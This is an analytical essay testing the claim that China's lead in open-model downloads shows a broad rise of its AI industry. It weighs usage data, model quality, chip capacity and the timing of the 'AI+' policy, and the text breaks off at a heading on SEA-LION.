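Hugging Face's next report, in August 2026, gave downloads by company. Google's models had 418 million downloads on the site in 2026 and Meta's had 227 million (Fortune, 2026). Qwen's had 2.045 billion, more than three times as many as the two American companies combined. Because these totals are for individual companies, they can't be compared with the 17.1 percent, but they make it very unlikely that China's lead was a brief effect of R1's release.

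The totals include models of any age, so a large total can mean that developers are choosing a model now or that they chose it years ago and never changed their code. The old embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, for example, had about three-quarters as many downloads as the entire Qwen family in the same months.

Alibaba's own figure for Qwen is more than 3 billion downloads on all platforms. Fortune presented this as the total for the past six months, but CCPIT presented it as cumulative. The cumulative version fits the other data better, because Qwen's 700 million downloads by January and 2.045 billion in 2026 add up to about 2.7 billion on Hugging Face alone.

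Counts of adapted models depend just as much on definitions. In March, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, or more than 200,000 including every model with Qwen in its tags. The August report gave a figure of 151,448, while Alibaba claimed more than 300,000. According to Constellation Research, the third-largest source of derivatives was Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-adapt versions of models, many based on Qwen. Repackaging also makes these figures harder to interpret, because a compressed copy of Qwen can count as a derivative even if nobody has changed what the model can do.

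Hugging Face published its fall report on 30 November. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal, led with the finding that Chinese models hold most of the places among the platform's most popular open models. Its main evidence of popularity is "likes" from users. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B collected nearly 19,000 in under three months. Likes are a reasonable measure of excitement but a poor substitute for downloads. When theCUBE Research compared the 25 most liked and the 25 most downloaded models of 2026, only one model was on both lists.

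## Does the download lead show that Chinese AI as a whole has risen?

China's first place in downloads is fairly secure, but Wei used it to support a much larger claim about the country's whole AI industry. That claim depends on three assumptions that Wei never spells out: that people use the models they download, that they use them because the models are good, and that the good models come from a broad industry rather than a few exceptional companies.

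The answer also depends on what "risen" means. Almost everyone agrees that Chinese AI has improved, including the American politicians who worry about it. The claim worth testing is that China has gained on the United States across the board, because a comparison with American downloads is relevant only to that claim.

### Downloads and use

OpenRouter, which counts the tokens each model processes, offers the best public check on the first step. Chinese models first passed American ones there in the week of 9 to 15 February 2026, processing 4.12 trillion tokens to the American models' 2.94 trillion, according to GMT8 Press' *China's AI usage surpasses the United States for the first time* (2026). CGTN called token consumption "a key indicator of real-world deployment".

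The lead was unsteady at first. In *Chinese AI Models Surpass US Peers by Global Usage*, Lv (2026) counted only three straight weeks in front by late March. The current unbroken run began in the week ending 3 May. By November the lead was very large. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November. The six Chinese models in the top nine processed 111.16 trillion of them, and the three American models processed 19.21 trillion. Models below ninth place handled about 80 trillion more, so the ratio of nearly six to one doesn't describe the whole platform.

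Some of this use is certainly foreign, and it clearly goes beyond downloading models out of curiosity. China Daily's *AI development should be innovative, inclusive and cooperative, not zero-sum* (2026) cites CNBC data on American companies that use OpenRouter. Chinese models have processed over 30 percent of those companies' tokens every week since February, with a peak of 46 percent.

Most of the evidence for this step, however, appeared after Wei's article. When China took the download lead in 2025, its open models averaged only about 13 percent of OpenRouter's tokens. In late November of that year, MiniMax's M2 was the only Chinese model in the top nine, according to Yicai Global. By January 2026, when Wei wrote, Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models had 72.7 percent of the tokens among open models, but closed American models were still ahead in total use.

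OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. Yicai Global points out that OpenRouter's data exclude developers' own paid services, cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run on their own machines. Most people who use ChatGPT or Claude never use OpenRouter. The People's Daily reported in November that China alone was processing more than 500 trillion tokens a day, while OpenRouter was handling about 30 trillion a day for the whole world. The two counts may define usage differently, but OpenRouter evidently handles only a small fraction of the world's AI use.

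Token counts also don't show how many people use a model. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) attributes 79 percent of November's tokens to accounts that behave like AI agents. An agent fixing a program resends its instructions, files and earlier results to the model at each step. In October the average agent request contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a human one. A few thousand programmers with busy agents could easily use more tokens than a much larger number of people who ask a chatbot for recipes.

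Free offers inflate the counts further. Sinolytics, a consultancy, attributes a jump of about 150 percent in weekly token use to two models being offered free, Tencent's Hy3 and an American model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. That was real use, but some of it would probably disappear if the companies began charging.

The Japanese newspaper Nikkei made a broader estimate that Chinese companies had about 15 percent of the global market for generative AI in November 2025, up from around 1 percent a year earlier. TrendForce's *Chinese AI Models Reportedly Hit ~15% Global Share in Nov. 2025* (2026) summarizes the estimate but doesn't explain whether the share refers to users, tokens or revenue. The numbers are close to OpenRouter's for the same period, so Nikkei may have used the same data, in which case its estimate adds little independent support. Six of the ten best models from Japanese companies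 were built on DeepSeek or Qwen, which is a more concrete finding than the market share.

Evidence about ordinary users is less favorable to China. The Wire China (2026) reported in February that China's top AI models had fewer regular users than the leading American ones. It cited Microsoft's estimate that 16.3 percent of people in China used a generative AI product in 2025. Alibaba and Tencent were running large New Year marketing campaigns to attract users. The Wire China concluded that the problem was weak demand, since there were plenty of good Chinese products.

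Microsoft's estimate may well be too low. The official figure of 602 million users in December 2025 is about 43 percent of the population, and an American company probably can't see much of what people do inside Chinese apps. ByteDance's Doubao had 345 million monthly users by September 2026, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). But ByteDance keeps Doubao's models closed, so its success adds nothing to the download share, which is a reasonable guide to what developers use but a poor one to what the public uses.

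### Use and quality

Developers choose models for price as well as quality, and many Chinese models are extremely cheap. Sinolytics compared DeepSeek's V4 Flash, at $0.28 per million output tokens, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, at $25. Five of the six Chinese models in November's top nine had "Flash" in their names, a common label for a company's faster and cheaper version. Roger Sheng, an analyst at the research company Gartner, attributed their success on OpenRouter to cost efficiency.

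In the week of 23 November, open-weight models handled 78 percent of OpenRouter's tokens, but closed models received nearly three-quarters of the spending. Closed models therefore earned roughly ten times as much per token. Customers can easily switch to a cheaper model on the platform, so those who pay the higher price presumably think they are getting something better.

China.org.cn, a Chinese state news portal, also acknowledged in *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026) that China's dominance in tokens had not necessarily brought an equal advantage in revenue. In software implementation, the type of task on which OpenRouter's customers spend the most, Claude Opus 5.5 took 22 percent of spending and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1 percent. Second place in that category is a strong result for an open-weight model and better evidence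 of quality than the trillions of cheap tokens.

Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, explained in January why companies will pay much more for a modestly better model. Suppose an employee has ten tasks a day. The best model can do eight or nine of them, and a weaker one can do five or six. The employee has to check all of the weaker model's work because they don't know in advance which tasks it will get wrong. A company that pays a programmer $200,000 a year will happily pay $200 a month for the best model instead of $20 or $50 for a weaker one.

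Chinese models are clearly strong compared with other open models. Lambert and Brand tracked scores from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. By those scores, China's best open model passed America's in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3, and China has led since. They add that a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in adoption, because people who want an open model usually pick the best one. China's large lead in downloads therefore doesn't show that its open models are much better.

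The comparison with closed models is less favorable to China, though the gap had become fairly small by late 2026. Hugging Face's fall report put Chinese models two to five months behind closed ones, according to 凤凰网. Zheng's *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (2026) notes that Chinese state media had earlier declared that the gap had "largely disappeared". Several experts broadly agreed, because Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 had approached or matched American models on certain benchmarks. The Chinese business press was more cautious. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) said in September that Chinese models led in volume "despite lacking in intelligent capabilities".

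A few months' delay matters little to a factory checking screens for scratches, but it matters much more to a company whose AI agents work unsupervised for hours, because a slightly weaker model has more chances to go wrong. The second step of the argument therefore holds in part, since wide use shows that Chinese models are good enough for most purposes but not that they are the best.

### What Chinese developers said that January

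Zhipu and Tsinghua University hosted a meeting called AGI-Next in Beijing on 10 January 2026, about a week before China Daily's website put together the English version of Wei's article. The speakers included the technical leaders of several companies behind China's download lead. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) translated much of the discussion.

Before the People's Daily published Wei's inference, Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, had already raised the main objection to it. Tang said "our gap might still be widening", because America's best models were mostly closed. A ranking of open models therefore leaves out the strongest competitors. Tang said recent open releases had excited people and made some think Chinese models had overtaken American ones, and described Chinese companies as playing in open source "to make ourselves feel good".

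The moderator asked the panel how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin Junyang, technical lead of the Alibaba team that made Qwen, the world's most downloaded open models, called this a dangerous question. He answered 20 percent and added that even this was very optimistic. Liu quotes the answer as "Below 20 percent" in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*.

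Lin's main reason was computing power. American companies might have ten to a hundred times as much, Lin said, and they put a huge amount of it into research on the next generation of models. Alibaba used most of its own to meet existing commitments to customers. Popularity can therefore burden a company with too few chips, because processing each new customer's requests leaves less computing power for research.

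Yao was more hopeful and called the probability "quite high". Yao argued that Chinese companies could quickly copy almost anything once someone had shown it was possible, and often improved on it, as they had with electric cars. But Yao thought they needed better chipmaking equipment, business customers willing to pay, and more researchers who would take risks on unproven ideas.

These speakers had their own reasons to stress the gap. The moderator closed the panel by appealing for more capital and computing power, and an industry can make a better case for support if it says it is behind. But Zhipu had just sold shares to the public, so Tang had something to lose by criticizing Chinese models. The speakers also disagreed with one another in public, which makes it less likely that they had rehearsed a plea for money.

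On 12 January, Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) reported the speakers' warning that the gap with closed American systems was wide and could grow. The state-run China Daily was much more optimistic that day, quoting Wei on the "systemic upgrade". Chinese media thus published both views openly. Wei and Tang were making different comparisons, and could both be right about their own. But Wei was wrong to draw a conclusion about the whole industry from a comparison that excluded most of America's best models.

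Tang's fear that the gap was widening now looks too pessimistic, given how close Chinese models were by July. But the reasons the speakers gave for the gap, especially the shortage of chips, still applied in November.

### Two companies, then many

DeepSeek and Qwen accounted for about five-sixths of China's 17.1 percent share of downloads. Longpre and colleagues credit DeepSeek with 9.6 percent of downloads and Qwen with 4.6 percent, while all other Chinese organizations together had 2.9 percent. If either DeepSeek or Qwen had published nothing that year, China would probably have finished behind the United States.

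DeepSeek's R1 alone could have put China ahead of the United States. It had 2.8 percent of downloads, more than twice China's lead. Without R1, China would have come second unless the model's users had chosen another Chinese one instead. R1 therefore explains the lead fairly well for the year Wei was describing, although Wei told China Daily that the data did not reflect "a single breakthrough".

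The field widened quickly after that. In March 2026 the four most used models on OpenRouter came from four Chinese companies: the phone maker Xiaomi, the Shanghai startup StepFun, MiniMax and DeepSeek. In October the top five came from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi, StepFun and Tencent, according to *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026). In late November, Tencent's Hy4 Flash debuted in fourth place with 10.2 trillion tokens. MiniMax and Moonshot had a little over 4 trillion each, according to *Los LLM chinos extienden su ventaja en el uso de API* (2026). Meituan released another large model that month.

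The leading Chinese developer has changed every few months, which is the best evidence that the success isn't an accident or the work of one team. MiniMax was the only Chinese developer in the top nine in November 2025, Xiaomi was first in March, and DeepSeek was first by October.

However, the largest developer still accounts for a great deal of the Chinese total, and which company that is depends on the measure:

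| Period | Measure | Largest Chinese developer | Its share of the Chinese total |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 to August 2025 | Downloads of recent models | DeepSeek | 56% |
| November 2023 to March 2026 | Cumulative downloads of language models | Alibaba (Qwen) | 82% |
| 5 to 11 October 2026 | OpenRouter tokens | DeepSeek | at least 47% |
| 16 to 22 November 2026 | OpenRouter tokens, top nine models | DeepSeek | 72% |

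Qwen's dominance in downloads depends heavily on small models. According to Lambert and Brand, six small Qwen3 models were downloaded 32.9 million times in February 2026, about as many as all the models from Zhipu, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. DeepSeek's strength is in very large models, which few people can run themselves but many use through services such as OpenRouter.

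Downloads can also miss new companies. Xiaomi released its MiMo-V2-Flash model in December 2025, and by January it was handling 27.2 percent of the open-model tokens that Lambert and Brand counted on OpenRouter, without a comparable number of downloads. Wei was relying on a measure that is bad at showing breadth. The number of companies able to release a competitive model is better evidence of a broad industry, and by late 2026 at least eight Chinese companies could do so.

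That is still a small group compared with the 5,300 AI companies that Wei mentioned. Neither downloads nor tokens show how the other companies are doing, since most of them don't publish large models.

### Chips and computing power

A strong AI industry also needs chips and data centers, and these are China's clearest weakness. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) reports that one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

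Huawei doesn't publish the site's capacity, so Epoch AI, an American research group, estimated it from satellite images. Its researchers identified the cooling equipment on the roofs and calculated how much heat it could remove, which shows roughly how much electricity the computers inside can use. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were probably in the buildings. They put the site's capacity at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a 2022 model, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Even at the top of that range, Horinger would have about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

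Cottier and Bye found just two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, still far below what Colossus 2 has now.

Two sites can't represent two countries, since China could have many medium-sized data centers instead of a few giant ones. An older national comparison, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), put the US share of the performance of the AI supercomputers it covered at about 75 percent and China's at 15 percent. That five-to-one gap is large but much smaller than the one between Horinger and Colossus 2.

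Everlyn and colleagues offer the best evidence on the other side. They mapped more than 1,000 Chinese facilities and put the country's data center capacity at over 24 gigawatts, more than 40 percent of the United States' 56 and well above the roughly 14 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa together. But gigawatts measure electricity, not computation, and many data centers run ordinary websites and storage. The buildings in Horinger's north zone, for example, are nearly identical to the others there but have so few cooling towers that Cottier and Bye doubt they contain powerful AI chips.

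Chinese-made chips also provide less computing power. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's main 2026 chip has about a seventh the performance of Nvidia's B300, so Huawei's chips will provide roughly 1/25 as much computing power in total as Nvidia's. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind through 2030, largely because American export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China.

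Chinese developers are in a better position than that ratio suggests because they aren't limited to Huawei. Laila Khawaja of Gavekal Research told Zheng that many American chips still reach China through the gray market and that Chinese firms can rent computing power abroad. Legal imports have been less reliable. According to DW's *Where is the US-China AI 'race' heading in 2026?* (2026), Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million of Nvidia's H200 chips by January, but Chinese officials were blocking them at the border while Beijing tried to build up its own chipmakers.

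The chip shortage undermines the best defense of Wei's inference, that only a country with enough talent, money and computing power could come first in downloads. China came first despite a severe shortage of computing power, so a high download share doesn't show that a country has enough chips. China's engineers deserve a lot of credit for that result, and Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Wire China that he was puzzled by how well they had kept pace with so much less computing power.

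Wei's claim of a systemic upgrade therefore holds for models. Many Chinese companies now make very good ones, developers around the world use them, and the gap with the best American models has shrunk to months. The claim does not hold for computing power, where China remains far behind, and the spending data suggest that it doesn't yet hold for revenue from business customers. The download share was weak evidence even for the claim about models, because two developers accounted for most of the lead in the year it covered.

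The share also misses some Chinese strengths that don't depend on language model downloads. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told DW that China seemed to be ahead of Western competitors in AI-powered robotics, and Everlyn and colleagues call ByteDance's Seedance the best video generator in the world.

The most promising sign for Chinese chips, the weak part of the system, is a trillion-parameter model that Meituan trained entirely on them. Cai Xunliang, who leads the project, told the People's Daily that his team had gradually solved problems such as getting the processors to give consistent results and keeping them fully busy. This shows that Chinese companies can train very large models without Nvidia, but not that they can get enough Chinese chips to do so as often, or on as large a scale, as their American competitors.

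## Did the "AI+" policy produce the lead?

In July 2026 MIIT's chief engineer, Wang Weiming, listed the 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models among the results of "AI+". Wei was more careful in January, writing only that the move toward applications was "closely linked" to the policy. "AI+" can't explain the lead that Wei cited, because the government published its main "AI+" document in the last week of the period that the MIT–Hugging Face study covers, too late to have any real effect on the figures. Earlier policies may have helped, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that two companies published good models for their own reasons.

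### How "AI+" became a policy

Hugging Face dates "AI+" to 2017 and describes it as a strategy of combining AI with industry early while building computing capacity. That fits the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council released in July 2017, but "AI+" was not the plan's name. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the phrase "AI +" appears in a passage on training people who know both AI and another field, such as economics or law.

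The name became a national policy almost seven years later. On 5 March 2024, Xinhua's *China to launch AI Plus initiative* (2024) announced it as new. The premier's annual work report covered it in only part of a sentence, and that sentence doesn't mention open source. In the official English text, Xinhua's *Report on the Work of the Government (II)* (2024), the promise to "launch an AI Plus initiative" appears under the digital economy, next to plans for big data and internationally competitive industry clusters.

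In the 2025 work report, the government added promises to support the wide use of large models and to develop AI phones, computers, cars and robots, according to *Chinese robots show skills* (2025), a summary from the central government's website. The policy briefing *Government work report reaffirms AI+ initiative* notes that local governments were by then working on their own "AI+" projects, and it names DeepSeek's worldwide success as a sign of the industry's momentum. In 2026 the government called for deepening and expanding the policy (quoted in Chen and Yin, 2026).

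Hugging Face's date is therefore wrong for the name "AI+" but reasonable for the idea. If "AI+" means the 2024 initiative, it had little time to produce a lead in 2025. It had plenty of time if the term covers everything the government has done to promote AI since 2017, but the claim is then hard to test because it is so broad.

### The State Council's opinions

The full policy came in the State Council's "opinions" on "AI+", dated 21 August 2025 and released five days later. Opinions of this kind are instructions to lower levels of government, and the State Council addressed these to every province and ministry (State Council, 2025). They cover six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The targets are for more than 70 percent of the relevant users to have new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 percent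 by 2030. Smart devices include phones, cars, robots and household appliances. By 2035, China should have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society".

Most of the document is about getting people and companies to use AI. It proposes smart machinery for farmers, virtual teachers for schools, and planning and emergency response systems for city governments. Open source is one of eight supporting measures, along with data, computing power and talent. The State Council wants to support open-source communities, reward contributors and create projects with international influence. It encourages universities to count open-source work toward students' course credits and professors' achievements. It also wants AI technology to be "open-source and accessible" as part of global cooperation.

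Ministries and local governments then had to turn this into their own plans. Chongqing issued its plan on 13 December 2025 and aimed to pass the 70 percent mark in 2026, a year before the national deadline. A plan for the energy sector, which CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls a spinoff of the August policy, covers uses such as predicting equipment failures and replacing people in dangerous mining work. The manufacturing plan, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, is more ambitious about open source. In it, the government promises to build a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem and to select 1,000 model companies.

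China proposed the foreign policy version, which has a similar name but different content, at a meeting on global development in New York in September 2025. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025) invites other countries to run their own "AI+" campaigns for public well-being, technology, industry, culture and talent. It doesn't mention open source. The Chinese press later connected the initiative to open source. In the People's Daily article *How China's 'AI+' initiative is powering shared global growth*, Liu (2026) introduces China as a global leader in open-source AI just before describing the initiative.

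The outline of China's 15th five-year plan (2026 to 2030) includes the commitment to open-source systems that the People's Daily quoted. The outline describes its purpose as setting out the state's strategic intentions, fixing the government's priorities and guiding the conduct of others. It can't have affected what people downloaded in 2025, though it could affect which models companies publish in 2027.

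### The timing

The policy's main documents line up with the study's period, August 2024 to August 2025, as follows:

| Released | Document | On open source or large models | Time left in the study's period |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | AI development plan | open source is a basic principle | all of it |
| March 2024 | Work report | nothing in the "AI Plus" sentence | all of it |
| March 2025 | Work report | wide use of large models | almost six months |
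| 26 August 2025 | State Council's opinions | support for open-source communities and projects | less than a week |
| September 2025 | International initiative | nothing on open source | none |
| March 2026 | Five-year plan | development of open-source systems | none |

The policy could have done little in those last few days of August, even if it had worked instantly. Training a model takes months, and the models that made up China's 17.1 percent were already online. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, seven months before the opinions. Hugging Face's data show that Chinese companies published noticeably more open models between February and July, also before the opinions.

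In the study, 17.1 percent is the share of Chinese models for the whole year that ended in August. CAICT, Wei's institute, probably misdescribed the figure in its January 2026 industry report, which presents it as the highest share that Chinese models had reached in any month up to December 2025. If CAICT were right, this argument would be weaker, because a peak in the autumn could have followed the opinions.

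The work reports of 2024 and 2025 are harder to rule out as causes. Because of the one-year filter, the models behind the 17.1 percent could date from as early as August 2023, so companies released many of them after the government first announced "AI Plus" in half a sentence about the digital economy in March 2024. But that announcement can't have caused the two most important companies to release their models openly, because both had already started. Alibaba published its first Qwen weights in August 2023, and DeepSeek published its first models that November.

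The timing is consistent with the "AI+" policy having contributed to the later lead. In Lambert and Brand's count of language models, most of China's lead over the United States built up after August 2025. But China was already gaining quickly, and Lambert and Brand changed their counting method that month. Both make it hard to tell how much the policy added, if anything.

### How a policy could raise downloads

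A government can make good free models more likely to exist, though it can't make programmers in other countries download them. It could encourage the development of such models in at least five ways, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

The "AI+" policy could provide money, since the State Council promised more public funding, government procurement and "patient capital", meaning investment that can wait years for a return. According to CAICT, non-state investors made 539 of the 738 disclosed institutional investments in Chinese AI in the first half of 2025, or 73 percent. This is limited evidence of a mostly private market, because CAICT classifies investors by who controls the fund's manager. A private manager investing a city government's money would therefore count as non-state. The count also doesn't show how large the deals were. More important for the download lead, Alibaba could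 pay for Qwen from its own business, and the Stanford team found little or no direct state support behind DeepSeek's success.

Cheap computing power could also help, especially for small companies and university labs. The government promised a unified national computing system in 2024, and the State Council wants computing to be affordable and available to everyone. There is no good evidence that subsidized computing produced R1 or the most popular Qwen models. More computing power could even make companies less open, since the chip shortage is one of their reasons for publishing weights.

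State demand is a more promising explanation in theory, but even heavy use by the Chinese state could add very little to Hugging Face's download counts. CAICT reports growing demand from government, finance and medicine for models that run on customers' own machines, because these users have strict rules about data, and open weights suit them well. However, a ministry needs to download a model only once to serve thousands of officials, and the study wouldn't count that download if it came from a Chinese site.

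The same problem affects support for open-source communities. By December 2025, Chinese model-sharing sites hosted 405,000 models, equal to 18 percent of the number on Hugging Face, up from 11 percent at the start of the year. CAICT puts downloads from these sites at 580 million in December 2024 and 1.44 billion in November 2025. The Huanxin community offers 78 industry models from state-owned companies, and the Modelers community has adapted more than a thousand models to Chinese chips. This is the clearest evidence that the state has helped build an open-source ecosystem, but it mostly concerns different downloads from those counted in China's reported lead.

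Finally, the government could have signaled to companies that openness was politically safe and welcome. This is the most plausible short-term effect. A manager deciding whether to publish an expensive model would notice that China's leaders approved of DeepSeek. However, the signal came at about the same time as R1's commercial success, and either could explain why other companies followed and why releases picked up in February.

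### The case for older policy

The 2017 plan supports the case for the policy better than the name "AI+" does. It lists "Open-Source and Open" among its four basic principles and calls for shared software platforms, public datasets and closer cooperation between companies and universities. An earlier "Internet+" plan for AI, which CSET also translated, already supported open-source platforms and ecosystems. The science ministry (MOST) issued rules for national AI "open innovation platforms" in its *Guidance on National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Open Innovation Platform Construction* (2019). The five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 encouraged companies to open their source code. Official support for openness was well established by the time DeepSeek was founded.

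Education may have mattered more than any of these. Under the 2017 plan, universities were to create AI majors and admit more master's and doctoral students in the field. A student who started university in 2018 could have had a master's degree by 2025, in time to work on the models that gave China its lead. This would explain why the plan had no visible effect on downloads for years. The Stanford team also counts education among the state's contributions.

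China's lead was so small that even a modest effect from public support could have produced it. With about 8 percent fewer downloads, China would have come second. If public support produced just under half the downloads of China's smaller developers, it put the country first even if it did nothing for DeepSeek or Alibaba. Chinese education, research funding and infrastructure quite possibly account for that much.

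With a lead this narrow, almost any factor could be called decisive, including DeepSeek's choice of licence and Meta's weak year, so this argument gives little reason to credit government policy in particular. Even if the policy did secure a narrow first place, that would not explain why China's share rose so steeply. The 2017 plan was in force throughout the years when American developers were far ahead, so something else must have changed in 2024 and 2025.

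The report from CAICT, Wei's own institute, credits "policy and market" with jointly driving the growth of a complete Chinese AI industry, much as Wei does. Its section on open models, however, attributes their rise to technical breakthroughs and good value for money, citing DeepSeek and Qwen as the leading examples, and doesn't credit "AI+" with the downloads.

### Companies first, then the state

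The other account starts with another basic principle of the same 2017 plan, "Market-Dominant", under which companies choose their own technical direction while the government handles planning, support and regulation. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) observed in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set its targets, and that the bureaucracy was "lurching into motion" behind them.

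Something similar seems to have happened with open models. DeepSeek and Alibaba published theirs, and other Chinese companies followed, forming the ecosystem that Hugging Face calls "organic". Seven months after DeepSeek released R1, one of the most influential open models in the world, the State Council set the goal of creating open-source projects with international influence.

A national policy also does not explain well why success was so uneven. "AI+" applied to every Chinese developer, but two companies accounted for about five-sixths of the country's downloads. Companies also still decided for themselves which models to open after the opinions appeared. Alibaba released its flagship Qwen 3 Max as a closed model only weeks later, in September 2025, and ByteDance kept its best models closed. If the government had been directing companies to open their models, Alibaba and ByteDance would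 have been the obvious ones to start with.

The Chinese government did contribute to the lead by letting companies publish their models and then praising them for it. Chinese companies need its permission for a great deal, and it could have stopped DeepSeek from giving R1's weights to American competitors. Its decision not to interfere was probably important, but "AI+" deserves no special credit for it.

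Company records could settle much of this. Minutes or messages from DeepSeek and Alibaba would show whether managers discussed government policy when they decided to publish weights. Records of grants, tax breaks and subsidized computing would show whether public support went to the models that people downloaded. If it went mainly to models that hardly anyone used, there would be very little reason to think the policy had an effect, except through education. Hugging Face could also check how many of the downloads came from Chinese public institutions.

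### Turning models into applications

What Wei wrote is closer to a separate claim, that "AI+" helps companies turn models into useful products. Wei's phrase about the policy's "in-depth implementation" echoes the title of the State Council's opinions. Both claims involve Chinese models and the same policy, but either could be true without the other. A developer in Nairobi who downloads Qwen adds to China's lead without any help from "AI+". A Chinese company can also build a successful application on an American model. CAICT mentions Chinese startups that made specialized tools from open models, and one of its examples, a legal assistant called Lawyer-LLaMA, takes its name from Meta's Llama.

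The policy is much better designed for this second purpose. The State Council wants national bases where companies can test applications before wider use, and rules that tolerate some failed experiments. It also wants to develop businesses that provide models and agents as services. These measures address a real problem, since CAICT acknowledges that companies still find AI hard to apply and often use it only superficially.

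CAICT found that production accounted for 25.9 percent of the uses of large models in industry, up from 18.8 percent. The national power company, State Grid, uses its own model in more than 600 kinds of task. These examples show that adoption is spreading, but not that "AI+" caused it. State Grid is state-owned and has a lot of money and data, so it might have built its model anyway. Production's share could also have risen because other uses, such as research and design, grew more slowly.

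Use was also growing quickly before the opinions came out. CAICT expected outside customers of China's public cloud services to use about 2,000 trillion tokens in 2025, more than 16 times the 114 trillion the research company IDC reported for 2024. Simply comparing 2026 with 2024 would therefore credit "AI+" with growth that was already happening. When Wei wrote in January 2026, the opinions were less than five months old and Chongqing's plan was about a month old, so most of the policy's effects could not have appeared yet.

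Local plans took effect at different times, which makes a better test possible. Researchers could compare factories in cities that acted early with similar factories in cities that waited, and check whether adoption diverged only after the plans took effect. They would have to account for ambitious cities often having stronger industries to begin with. Comparing companies that narrowly qualified for support with those that narrowly missed it would be more convincing. Both tests should measure output, costs or defects, because a company that has to meet a 70 percent target can easily install an AI agent that nobody uses.

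## Have Chinese firms moved from open releases to applications abroad?

In January 2026 Wei described China's influence abroad as moving from open-source contributions to practical applications. Zhipu and MiniMax, two model developers that listed their shares in Hong Kong that month, have since reported very fast growth, most of it from selling access to models rather than finished applications. Applications did not replace open releases, as Chinese companies also kept publishing open models, including the largest yet.

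### The examples in Wei's article

Wei's examples are hard to check. Wei names two Gulf projects, NEOM and Smart Dubai, but no Chinese company working on either, and gives no contract or date. Wei names no customers in the examples from factories, farms and forests. Four days after Wei's English text appeared, China Daily repeated the Gulf and factory claims in nearly the same words. That article quotes Wei throughout, so it is not an independent source.

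Wei mentions AI combined with the "Internet of Things" (networks of connected sensors) for NEOM and Smart Dubai. In such a system, meters and cameras send readings to a control centre, where software looks for water leaks, power faults or intruders. An open language model could help operators query the data in plain English or Arabic, but the system would work without one. Both projects also began several years before DeepSeek released R1. A contract notice from either government would show who is doing the work, and a technical description would show whether it involves an open model.

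The factory example is more closely related to the download story. For visual inspection, a model trained on pictures of good and faulty parts flags defects in photographs of each part. Predictive maintenance uses readings such as vibration and temperature. Engineers can build either from a small open model, as Luong argued in the "Two Loops" paper, but they built both long before Chinese open models became popular. Wei doesn't say which method the suppliers used. Some electronics plants in Vietnam also belong to Chinese manufacturers, and a manufacturer that keeps its usual supplier when it moves production abroad is not really a new foreign customer.

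Drones depend least on downloads. A buyer gets an aircraft, a camera and software that recognises smoke or a damaged cable, and chooses it for its price, range and reliability. Wei's photograph of a DJI drone in Peru, supplied by DJI, is good evidence that Chinese drones work in Latin America, which few people would dispute. But it shows engineers protecting a glacier, not fighting a fire or inspecting a power line. The claim that drones cut response times "from hours to minutes" comes without a place, a date or a starting figure.

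Crop diagnosis is the most promising of the five. China Daily reports that Alibaba and Huawei have been promoting open models to African startups, but it doesn't name the model behind the Nairobi programmers' app. If the model is Chinese, the app is an example of a Chinese open model used abroad, but the app itself is Kenyan. Chinese companies might still profit from selling hardware. According to China Daily, Huawei and ZTE have supplied much of Africa's data centre and network equipment, and the Chinese company Transsion makes many of the continent's phones.

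The hospital MRI scanner in Málaga is the best-documented example, since the People's Daily credits the photograph to its own photographer. It is also the weakest evidence of an AI application, because neither the caption nor Wei's text mentions any AI in the scanner, and an MRI machine is mainly magnets and electronics.

The five examples may all be accurate. Chinese companies were already strong exporters of drones, cameras and network equipment, and adding AI to those products is a natural next step. But if the applications spread this way, we could learn very little about them from changes in China's share of model downloads.

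### SEA-LION, a direct case

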